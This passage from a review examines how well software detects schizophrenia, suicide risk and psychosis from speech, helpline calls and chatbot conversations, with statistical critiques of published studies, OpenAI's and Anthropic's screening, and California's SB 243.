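Most people diagnosed with schizophrenia take antipsychotic drugs, and healthy controls do not. These drugs can affect how much a person says, so a program might detect treatment instead of illness. In the Berlin study, coherence did not differ significantly between the 62 patients who took antipsychotics and the nine who did not, but nine people is a small group for this comparison. The Japanese model adjusted for age and sex but not for medication.

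The first-episode patients in He and colleagues' study provide better evidence that medication does not fully explain incoherent speech. Most had taken antipsychotics for less than two weeks in their lives, yet they were the least coherent group. The people with chronic schizophrenia had been ill for more than three years but were stable, with no hospital stay in the past year. Their speech was closer to normal, and their delusions were milder. Stage of illness is therefore hard to separate from current severity and treatment, and a model trained on patients in crisis may miss people who are stable.

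Education is a different problem because it affects everyone's vocabulary and sentence structure. In the Japanese study, patients and controls differed significantly in years of education, which the researchers knew for only 51 patients and 70 controls. The three main features remained significant when the researchers adjusted for education in this smaller group. *Automated measures of speech content and speech organization in schizophrenia* (Minor, Lundin and colleagues, 2023) found that several speech measures varied with education, income and race. A cutoff chosen in one group could therefore produce more false alarms in another.

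Adjusting for education could remove part of the real difference, because a short education may be a result of schizophrenia, which often begins in early adulthood and can interrupt a person's studies. Matching people by their parents' education would avoid some of this problem. Comparing repeated recordings of the same person would avoid more of it, since schooling and background stay the same, but that requires measures that are stable when the patient is stable. Minor and colleagues found that none of their measures had excellent test-retest reliability.

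## Suicide risk in clinical interviews and crisis-line conversations

Studies of suicide risk in conversation differ most in the standard they use to score the software. Some use the content of a message, some use a clinician's or counsellor's rating of the person, and a few use what the person did afterwards. Papers of all three kinds describe the task as detecting or predicting suicide risk.

### Messages that mention suicide

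*PsyGUARD* (Qiu, Ma and Lan, 2024) sorts 14,800 messages into 11 categories for use in Chinese online counselling. Five cover suicidality: attempts, preparation for an attempt, plans, active ideation (wanting to kill oneself) and passive ideation (feeling one would be better off dead). The other six are self-injury, thoughts of self-injury, aggression by the user, aggression against the user, questions about suicide that don't concern the user's own intentions, and unrelated messages.

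Only 3,000 of the messages come from conversations between clients and human counsellors. People wrote another 4,000 to a machine, 4,000 come from an open collection of mental health dialogues, and 3,800 are social media posts. The average message has 30 Chinese characters. Three final-year psychology students labelled each message by majority vote, and the labels describe only the text. Their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two annotators) was only 0.51 to 0.57 in trial batches, but it stayed above 0.7 after the team revised the categories.

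A fine-tuned RoBERTa classified 92% of the test messages correctly, compared with 83% for the best prompted version of GPT-4. About 73% of the messages are unrelated to suicide, self-injury or aggression, so a program that always answered "unrelated" would have scored about 73%. The average F1 over all 11 categories is more informative, at 0.70 for RoBERTa and 0.49 for GPT-4. Even this average is unreliable, because the whole dataset has only 22 messages about preparing for an attempt, and the test set is a tenth of the data.

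RoBERTa often misclassified messages about an attempt as one of the other suicidal categories. This matters because Qiu and colleagues' system alerts a human counsellor immediately only when it detects an attempt. In the other cases, a language model first asks the user screening questions. RoBERTa also raised false alarms over messages that mentioned death and over questions about suicide from people who were not suicidal, including questions about how to help a friend.

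Qiu and colleagues then tried the system on 1,000 messages from a counselling service on WeChat, where it detected suicidal ideation with 95.2% accuracy. They do not report how many of these messages expressed suicidal ideation. If the share was the same as in their dataset, a program that labelled every message as non-suicidal would have been about 79% accurate.

### Ratings by clinicians and counsellors

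Pestian and colleagues recruited 379 adults and children at three sites for the Suicide Thought Markers study, published in 2017. Some were suicidal, some had a mental illness but were not suicidal, and some had neither problem. According to *A Feasibility Study Using a Machine Learning Suicide Risk Prediction Model*, all the suicidal participants had been admitted to an emergency department or psychiatric unit because of their condition. The researchers trained classifiers on the interview transcripts, leaving out one interview at a time for testing.

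The AUROC was 0.93 for telling suicidal people from healthy ones, but 0.87 when the comparison group also included people with a mental illness. The second comparison is closer to the one a clinic needs to make, but 0.87 still overstates how well the method would work there, because many people in the comparison group were healthy. If the two comparison groups were equally large and the classifiers worked equally well on healthy people in both analyses, the AUROC for telling suicidal patients from other patients would be about 0.81. The "over 90% accuracy" reported in the feasibility study's summary therefore applies only to the comparison with healthy people, and the figure is an AUROC rather than an accuracy.

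Much shorter recordings might also contain signs of suicide risk. Cui, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection Using Whisper and Large Language Models*, recorded 1,179 Mandarin-speaking pupils aged 10 to 18 at 47 schools in Guangdong. They analysed answers to "How would you describe yourself?", which lasted 46 seconds on average. Using the MINI-KID, a structured diagnostic interview for children and adolescents, they classified 53.5% of the pupils as at risk. That share is high because the researchers had picked many pupils for a history of suicidal behaviour or self-harm.

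Their best system classified 96 of the 119 test pupils correctly, an accuracy of 0.807. It took a vote among three models that combined the sound of the voice with the transcript, and the published figure is the researchers' best result. A single language model, Baichuan2, used the transcript alone and averaged 0.763 over five training runs, or about five fewer pupils classified correctly. Answering "at risk" for everyone would have scored about 0.54. A prompted model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, scored lower still despite being given five worked examples, mainly because it gave no clear answer for 45 pupils.

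Results were much weaker on a similar task in the SpeechWellness Challenge, a competition with recordings of 600 Chinese adolescents, half of them at risk according to the MINI-KID. *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to pick out anything in the transcripts that might relate to suicidal thoughts, then combined its notes with an audio model. The best system correctly classified 68% of the 100 people in the development set and 54% of the 100 in the test set, where guessing would score 50%. Cui and colleagues got 69% with a similar combination of models on their own recordings, so the competition's task was probably harder. That doesn't explain the whole gap, because the organisers' simpler system scored 61% on the same test set.

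Callers in real crisis calls usually talk about what is wrong, which is an advantage for detecting risk. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem et al., 2026) analysed 383 calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline, each lasting five to ten minutes. Operators fill in the ideation items of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a standard questionnaire, during the call. The researchers turned these items into two yes-or-no labels, which could both apply to the same call. A call counted as milder ideation if the caller wished to be dead or had non-specific suicidal thoughts, and as high risk if the caller had thought about how to do it, had some intent to act, or had a specific plan.

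Voice recordings can identify callers, so the helpline transcribed the calls and removed names on its own computers. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the Arabic transcripts and on machine translations of them into English. The table gives the results for their two main models, AceGPT for Arabic and Llama for English, each with 70 billion parameters.

| Label and language | Calls with the label | Found | False alarms | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
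|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder ideation, Arabic | 39 of 75 | 29 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Milder ideation, English | 39 of 75 | 30 | 9 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| High risk, Arabic | 18 of 60 | 12 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| High risk, English | 18 of 60 | 16 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.93 |

High risk was easier to recognise than milder ideation, although it was rarer. Ma and colleagues think this is because people talk about a plan or an intention directly, while milder ideation sounds much like general distress. AUROC was higher for high risk in eight of the ten combinations of model and language. The difference was less clear in the models' yes-or-no answers, where macro-F1 was higher for high risk in only five of the ten. Fine-tuning greatly improved the Arabic model, which had found none of the 18 high-risk calls without it.

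These scores may overstate how well suicide risk can be detected from what callers say. The operator assesses the caller during the call, so the transcript probably contains the questions used to assign the label and the caller's answers. The questionnaire's rules also let operators skip some items, so whether the operator asked about plans may itself be informative, as Ellie's follow-up questions were in DAIC-WOZ. Ma and colleagues do not describe removing the operator's words. They also split the data by call, and the helpline is anonymous, so someone who called twice could be in both the training and test sets.

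This matters for claims that software can recognise danger an operator has not asked about, but it would matter little if the software only had to check whether the operator recorded an answer correctly. Ma and colleagues say their model can at best reproduce operators' judgement and "does not predict suicidal behaviour".

### Callers who later acted

The Beijing Suicide Research and Prevention Center runs a hotline that follows up with its callers, so researchers can test predictions. *An Exploratory Deep Learning Approach for Predicting Subsequent Suicidal Acts* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) started with 8,838 people who called between 2015 and 2017. Within 12 months of the call, 746 (8.4%) attempted or died by suicide. The study did not count self-harm without intent to die.

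The operators rate callers on a scale from 0 to 16 that covers factors such as suicidal plans, depression, hopelessness, recent life events and past attempts. A score of 8 or more means high risk. Song and colleagues compared these ratings with a neural network that used audio from the first 30 minutes of each call. They tested both on 155 callers who later engaged in suicidal behaviour and 155 who did not.

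In *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) used transcripts from the same hotline, where calls average about an hour. Privacy rules required the full transcripts to stay inside the hospital, so a small local model, ChatGLM2-6B, first summarised each call in segments of 2,000 characters. GPT-4 then used the anonymised summaries to score the caller's risk on the operators' scale. In one version, the prompt also included six earlier callers as examples, three of whom had later engaged in suicidal acts. The test set had 46 callers, 20 of whom later engaged in suicidal acts.

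Neither paper reports how many flagged callers later acted, but only one set of whole numbers fits their percentages. The last column of the table shows what share of flagged callers would have later acted if 8.4% of callers overall had, as in the hotline's full group, instead of about half.

| Method | Callers tested | Flagged | Flagged callers who later acted | Share in the test | Share at the hotline's real rate |
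|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song, audio network | 310 | 216 | 132 | 61% | 13% |
| Song, operators' scale | 310 | 197 | 121 | 61% | 13% |
| Chen, GPT-4 with six examples | 46 | 28 | 18 | 64% | 18% |
| Chen, GPT-4 without examples | 46 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 52% |
| Chen, GPT-4 and operators' scale | 37 | 19 | 13 | 68% | 23% |
| Chen, operators' scale | 37 | 22 | 9 | 41% | 9% |

With examples in its prompt, GPT-4 flagged 28 callers, 18 of whom (64%) later engaged in suicidal behavior. At the actual rate of suicidal behavior among the hotline's callers, about four in five of the people it flagged would not engage in it within the follow-up period.

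Song and colleagues emphasise that their network's F1 was 2.4 percentage points higher than the operators', but this gain came from flagging more people rather than from greater accuracy. Applied to all 8,838 callers, the network would flag about 5,020 (57%). Compared with the operators' scale, it would find about 53 more of the people who later acted and raise about 418 more false alarms.

GPT-4 without examples has the best figure in the table. At the real-world rate, an estimated 52% of the callers it flags would later act. But it raised only one false alarm among the 26 callers who did not act, and a second would lower that share to 35%. It also missed 11 of the 20 people who later acted.

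Chen and colleagues mainly claim that GPT-4 works best when combined with the operators' scale, with an F1 of 0.765 against 0.750 for GPT-4 alone. The published percentages imply that the combined result covers only 37 callers, although Chen and colleagues report complete ratings for all 46. The two scores therefore come from different groups of callers, and the difference between them is not evidence that adding the scale helps. They also report a gain of nearly 28 points over the scale alone, but this mostly reflects the scale's poor performance in this small group, where its F1 was 0.49, compared with 0.69 among Song and colleagues' 310 callers.

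Chen and colleagues kept only callers with complete follow-up interviews, which could leave out people who attempted suicide and were then harder to reach. Their paper refers to 12 months of follow-up but describes a schedule of calls that ends after 90 days.

### Why suicidal talk is a poor guide to later acts

A person can hide suicidal intent or not have formed it yet. Chen and colleagues describe a 13-year-old girl who talked about family pressure and helplessness but expressed no explicit suicidal intent. The operator and GPT-4 both scored her risk at 6 out of 16, below the cutoff for high risk, and she later attempted suicide. Song and colleagues point out that callers need time to trust an operator, and may conceal things or answer carelessly before then.

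The opposite error is more common, because far more people think about suicide than attempt it. Two datasets show a similar imbalance, although they count messages rather than people. Qiu and colleagues' dataset has 2,809 labels for ideation and 118 for an attempt. In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, a Chinese project that searched social media for people at risk, 81% of 2,786 suicidal comments expressed ideation and 5% mentioned an attempt.

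The imbalance limits how well even software that recognises suicidal talk perfectly can predict who will act. Of the Beijing hotline's callers, 8.4% later acted. If half of all callers had talked about suicide, including everyone who later acted, the software would have flagged 50% of callers, and only about 17% of those flagged would have gone on to act.

Helping people also changes the outcome the software is supposed to predict. When a caller is in imminent danger, the Beijing operators may agree on a safety plan with the caller, contact family or friends, or call the police. They also call people back over the following months. If this help prevents an attempt, researchers count the high rating as a false alarm. The problem is worst for the operators' own ratings, because a high rating prompts the extra help. Comparing software with operators on such data is therefore unfair to the operators,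 especially if they are good at their job.

Another of Chen and colleagues' cases shows how hard such results are to interpret. A 32-year-old man expressed a strong wish to die, and both the operator and GPT-4 rated him as high risk, but he did not attempt suicide during follow-up. The researchers still consider the rating meaningful because he needed attention. That is reasonable, but it treats the rating as a judgement of his state at the time, when the study had set out to test whether ratings predicted suicide attempts.

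### The dispute over prediction

Far more evidence on later suicidal acts comes from outside conversation research. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Most of the models used health records, insurance claims or national registers, so the results do not show how much transcripts could improve prediction.

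| Outcome and design | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort studies | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort studies | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control studies | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 16% |

A cohort study tests a model on a whole group of patients, while a case-control study selects people who harmed themselves and compares them with people who did not. Case-control studies often use equal numbers of each, as Song and colleagues did. Spittal and colleagues warn that the case-control design exaggerates accuracy, and in their results case-control studies have by far the highest AUROC and sensitivity.

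They also calculate a positive likelihood ratio, which shows how much a flag should change someone's estimate of the risk:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

odds after a flag = odds before × LR+

The pooled ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9, compared with 1.6 for the Beijing audio network and 2.3 for GPT-4 with six examples. At a ratio of 1.6, a flag raises the odds that a caller will act from about 1 in 11 to 1 in 7. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hotline models because the record-based models usually flag only a small fraction of patients, and a strict cutoff tends to raise the ratio. GPT-4 without examples was similarly strict, with a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.96, almost the same as the pooled figures for suicide.

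Spittal and colleagues conclude that such models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding which patients should get intensive treatment. More than half of the people who go on to harm themselves or die by suicide are classified as low risk. They recommend assessing the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering all of them effective aftercare. They also worry that a low score can be falsely reassuring. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

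Defenders of these models distinguish a prediction from the decision made with it. *The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models*, a response to a 2025 article by Cockburn and Large, argues that critics blame predictions for faults in how services allocate scarce resources. For example, a hospital could use an accurate estimate of a 6% risk well, by offering a flagged patient a phone call, or badly, by refusing care to everyone else.

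Both sides can cite one large study of 89,957 patients in a Boston-area hospital system. Becker's Behavioral Health covers it in *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*. Spittal and colleagues include it in their review, where the model has a sensitivity of 0.70 but a positive predictive value of only 2.2%. A suicide attempt followed in 0.4% of the records, so the people flagged still had about five times the average risk.

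Whether that is useful depends on what happens to the people flagged. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which following patients up with regular contact was cost-effective if a model had a sensitivity of at least 17% at a specificity of 95%. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the minimum sensitivity was 36%. Their own pooled figures meet both thresholds. They object that such a policy would still deny help to most of the people who need it. This is a strong argument against using a score to withhold treatment, but a weaker one where everyone gets the basic service and flagged people get additional help.

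### The case for triage

Triage means deciding whom to help first, which requires judging present risk rather than predicting future behaviour. If ten people are waiting for a counsellor and one has just written about a suicide plan, that person should be answered first, whether or not they would have gone on to act. A false alarm makes the other nine wait a few minutes longer, while a missed case leaves someone in danger at the back of the queue. The most relevant evidence for triage comes from studies of present risk in messages, where software does best.

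Ma and colleagues propose using their model to choose calls for a supervisor to review, decide whom to ring back first, and remind operators to complete the assessment. Among 100 calls, 30 of them high risk, their best high-risk model would flag about 37 and miss 3 of the high-risk ones. If only 10 were high risk, it would flag about 22 and miss one. A supervisor could probably manage either number. Before the model is used, the researchers want it tested on consecutive calls and want staff to have an estimate of how many extra reviews to expect each week.

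The argument works better for text services than for telephones. Someone who contacts a chat service can describe their problem while waiting, and software like PsyGUARD needs only one message. A telephone caller has usually said nothing before an operator picks up. The models from Beirut and Beijing use speech from a call that is under way or finished, so they could help decide who gets a follow-up call but not who gets answered first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system is too slow to assist operators in real time.

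Prioritising callers also helps less if the software flags too many of them. At its published cutoff, the Beijing audio network would move 57% of callers to the front, which would barely shorten the wait for the most urgent. Anyone the software fails to flag would wait longer than before, and that could include a girl who mentions only trouble at home. A service could limit this harm by setting a maximum wait for everyone and letting counsellors overrule the order.

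None of these studies measured waiting times. Researchers could test the effect of ordering the queue by software directly by randomly assigning shifts to that queue or the usual one, then comparing how long people in immediate danger waited and how many people gave up before anyone answered.

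## Chatbot companies' screening of conversations for suicidality and psychosis

Chatbot companies have to find people in trouble among hundreds of millions of users, most of whom want help with things like emails or homework, whereas crisis lines screen people who have called because they are in trouble. The best-known figures on how many chatbot users are in trouble come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025.

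### OpenAI's estimates

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidality | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change significantly as its methods develop. MPR News (2026) calculated that 0.15% of 900 million users is about 1.35 million people a week. Similarly, 0.07% is 630,000 people.

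These estimates are based on what people type, so they miss suicidal users whose messages show no sign of it. The two figures for suicidality also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI does not report the share of users who express any suicidal thoughts, but it is presumably higher than 0.15%.

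OpenAI's definitions for the psychosis category include psychosis and mania as well as "less severe signals, such as isolated delusions", but the 0.07% refers only to possible emergencies. OpenAI has no separate category for depression because it considered that its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases.

### What OpenAI documents about its method

The screening probably has four steps: someone writes down what counts as a sign of suicidality or psychosis, software flags conversations that match, clinicians rate samples, and the user gets a different reply or a referral. OpenAI has described parts of every step, some of them in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The last column lists what OpenAI does not appear to have published.

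| Step | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | OpenAI has detailed guides ("taxonomies"), which outside experts reviewed | The guides themselves |
| Flagging | The tools include classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists | Sensitivity, specificity, cutoffs, accuracy by language |
| Clinicians' ratings | Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 of the models' replies | Any check of whether flagged users were suicidal or psychotic |
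| Response | Retrained replies, helpline numbers, a switch to a safer model, alerts to other people | How often each of these follows a flag |

The clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This figure does not measure how well they, or the software, could recognise a suicidal user. It also includes agreement by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if half the replies were undesirable, and about 0.09 to 0.28 if a fifth were.

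OpenAI's test scores, too, measure the chatbot's replies. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with the company's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. For psychosis, mania and delusions, compliance rose from 27% to 92%. Language models graded the replies, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison complained that OpenAI gives "vanishingly little detail" about what these benchmarks test.

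### Why the false-positive rate matters so much

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% screens a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are true cases. It flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Only 1,350 of its 11,335 flags, or about 12%, are correct. Improving the specificity could raise that share far more than improving the sensitivity could.

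| Specificity | Correct flags per million users | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |

A real detector may well have a specificity above 99%, because most messages to a chatbot are about everyday topics, such as spreadsheets or dinner, and are easy to rule out. The difficult cases are jokes, song lyrics, fiction and worries about a friend. Worries about a friend also misled Qiu and colleagues' classifier for online counselling. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, as with a medical test for a rare disease.

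False positives also distort the estimate of how many suicidal users there are. The detector with 99% specificity would flag 1.13% of users, over seven times the true share. Anyone who knows the sensitivity and the false-positive rate (1 minus the specificity) can correct for this:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

OpenAI does not say whether its 0.15% is the share its software flagged or a corrected figure. If it is the flagged share, the false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.15%, but even that rate could account for most of the estimate. Assuming a sensitivity of 90%, the true share would be 0.17% with no false positives, 0.11% if the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, and 0.06% if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000.

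Errors also accumulate when software checks every message. If the software wrongly flags one in 10,000 messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 non-suicidal messages a week has a 0.5% chance of being flagged at least once that week. That is more than three times OpenAI's estimate for true cases.

Reviewers can check a sample of flags to find out how many are right. The number of cases the software misses is much harder to estimate, because missed cases are rare among unflagged users. In the example with 99% specificity, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain only one or two.

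### From a flag to an alert

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months before the estimates, described two ways ChatGPT's safeguards failed. The software that blocks harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was. In long conversations, ChatGPT might give a helpline number at the first mention of suicide but an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI also gave an example of mania that ChatGPT might miss, in which a user who has not slept for two nights says they are invincible and can drive around the clock, and ChatGPT treats it as play.

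In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send conversations showing acute distress to a slower reasoning model. It also introduced alerts for parents who link their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones for a limited time. OpenAI reports that safe replies improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It does not give the starting rate, so the rise could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

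OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose another adult for ChatGPT to contact. That person has to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message without any of the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

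Human review should remove many false flags, but it limits how many conversations a company can act on. At five minutes each, reading 1.35 million conversations a week would take about 2,800 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with disturbing material across millions of messages. Alerts can therefore cover only a small share of the users OpenAI counted, either because few users enrol or because the cutoff for review is much stricter than the one for the count.

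Enrolment may be the tighter limit on ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it in voice mode, the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, so they may be reluctant to name a contact.

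These alerts cover self-harm and, for teenagers, eating disorders and violence. OpenAI describes no equivalent alert for psychosis. In an example OpenAI gives, a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts should get a calmer reply and a suggestion to talk to a doctor or friend.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, takes a simpler approach. Its December 2025 post on users' well-being describes a small model that scans conversations and triggers a banner with helplines. The model is designed to flag fiction centred on suicide as well as users who may be suicidal, so a flag does not necessarily mean that the user is at risk. Anthropic's published scores, like OpenAI's, measure the chatbot's replies rather than the accuracy of the screening. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations.

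### Outside tests and reported misses

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT's parental alerts in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played teenagers in crisis for a few minutes to an hour. One character, 14-year-old "Amara", asked for a plan to end her life. None of the parent accounts received an alert.

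During weeks of broader testing, accounts with long histories produced four alerts. Two came before a new teen mode launched in August 2026, one three hours after the first serious message and the other three days after. The two after the launch came within an hour. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on the severity of a message.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. OpenAI replied that parents and teenagers must link their accounts about three hours before alerts can work, and some of the test accounts were newer than that. Others were older, so the delay does not explain every miss, but Common Sense Media does not report how many of each there were. Four alerts are also too few to establish what triggers them. Because every character was in crisis, the experiment could not measure how often parents of healthy teenagers get false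 alarms.

In teen mode, ChatGPT also failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that child psychiatrists had judged necessary. The test measured the whole product rather than detection alone, so ChatGPT may have recognised some of these crises and still replied badly. An earlier assessment by Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people.

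Some outside tests are too small to give more than a rough estimate. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a digest on an app maker's website, mentions a consumer health chatbot that showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%.

Specialised apps are not necessarily better at detection. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* rated the therapy app Wysa an "unacceptable" risk, partly because it failed to recognise warning signs, but found apps that involve licensed professionals safer. In the organisation's tests of mental health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

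Lawsuits allege a different kind of failure, in which software detects the danger and nobody acts. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025) reports on Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, in which case a more sensitive detector would not have helped him.

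### What California's SB 243 requires

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates "companion chatbots", which it defines broadly enough to cover more than apps sold as virtual friends. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, publish details of it, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. New York has a similar law. California will also require operators to report every year to its Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025).

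California's SB 243 requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). This requirement doesn't specify a method or a minimum accuracy. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have made companies report how many times they detected suicidal ideation and undergo regular independent audits. The final law instead requires them to report the number of crisis referrals. That number will be hard to interpret because a company can raise it by showing its crisis banner to more people who don't need it, which in Anthropic's case could include novelists writing about suicide.

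No one appears to have validated a method for this purpose by comparing a detector's flags on ordinary chatbot conversations with clinical assessments of the same users. The Columbia scale that Lebanon's helpline uses is an established measure of suicidal ideation, but it requires asking the person questions. A chatbot could ask them too, as Qiu and colleagues' counselling system does with users whose messages suggest suicidal thoughts. That would be a reasonable reading of the law. Software would still have to decide whom to ask, however, and some people would conceal their intentions.

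Companies have so far interpreted the requirement loosely. The "Evidence-based Methods" section of Anthropic's published protocol cites in-house expertise, outside partners, "evidence-based frameworks" and best practices, but names no questionnaire and gives no error rate. A company could do better by inviting a random sample of flagged users, and a larger sample of unflagged ones, to a confidential interview with a clinician. Many would decline, and those who accepted might differ from the rest, but the interviews could still give a rough estimate of the error rates, which nobody outside the companies has now.

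### Privacy and the duty to act

People confide in chatbots partly because they expect no consequences. A post on the suicide prevention website Speaking of Suicide (2025), written by someone who once hid suicidal thoughts, argues that it is unfair to blame ChatGPT for a young woman's secrecy, because people have long confided in diaries and unsent letters. If users expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop mentioning suicide, and the company will lose the chance to offer them a helpline. In August 2025, OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police.

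Unlike a diary, a chatbot can recognise a suicide plan and answer the person who wrote it. Scanning conversations for danger makes it harder for a company to argue that it had no responsibility to respond. Fortune (2025) reported on seven lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and harmful delusions. OpenAI has since said that a court combined several such cases into one California proceeding.

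OpenAI has become more willing to intervene, but more for some users than for others. It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. It restated this policy after Canada's AI minister called its failure to report a future mass shooter "very disturbing", according to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?* For users under 18, OpenAI has said that it might also involve the police in rare cases of acute distress. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this could be "very reasonable" when parents cannot be reached, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. OpenAI also argues that occasionally alerting parents by mistake is better than staying silent.

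That argument is convincing for some responses but not others. An unnecessary banner wastes a few seconds of the user's time, so a company can reasonably show one even if only 12% of its flags are right. A message to a friend the user chose in advance reveals something private, but the user agreed to it. A police visit can frighten or endanger someone who was writing a story, so it would need far better evidence than an automatic flag.

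Even a correct alert can do harm. In the test script, "Amara" lives with an abusive father, and her tester told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. Common Sense Media still counts the missing alerts about her as a failure of the product.

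## How the labels were made and how far they can be trusted

A model's score measures how well its predictions match the labels. Some of the people who assigned those labels never heard the conversation that the model reads, while others based their labels on that conversation alone.

| Conversation | Who or what assigned the label | When | Based on the same conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with Ellie | The participant, on the PHQ-8 | Before the interview | No |
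| Primary care visits | The patient, on the PHQ-9 | During the trial | No |
| Therapy sessions | Publisher's metadata, said to record the clinician's view of the main concern | Presumably after the session | Probably |
| New York interviews, later psychosis | Researchers, in repeated symptom interviews | 3 to 16 months later for the five who became psychotic | No |
| Japanese conversations, schizophrenia | An existing diagnosis | Before the recording | No |
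| Diaries and picture descriptions, disorganised speech | Human raters | Afterwards | Yes |
| Chinese counselling messages | Three psychology students | Afterwards | Yes |
| Lebanese helpline calls | The operator, on a suicide risk scale | During the call | Yes |
| Beijing hotline calls | The caller's later suicidal acts | Up to 12 months later | No |
| ChatGPT conversations | No published label for users | – | – |

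Most depression research relies on patients' own answers. In Mandal and colleagues' list of rating scales, patients fill in seven of the eight for depression, while clinicians complete all five for schizophrenia. Because of this reliance on self-report, Kang and colleagues describe their work on DAIC-WOZ as depression screening rather than diagnosis, although a diagnosis is itself a less dependable standard than it sounds.

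### Agreement between clinicians

Two clinicians who rarely diagnose depression will agree about most people even if each picks the few cases at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of people on whom two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on whom they would agree by chance, then

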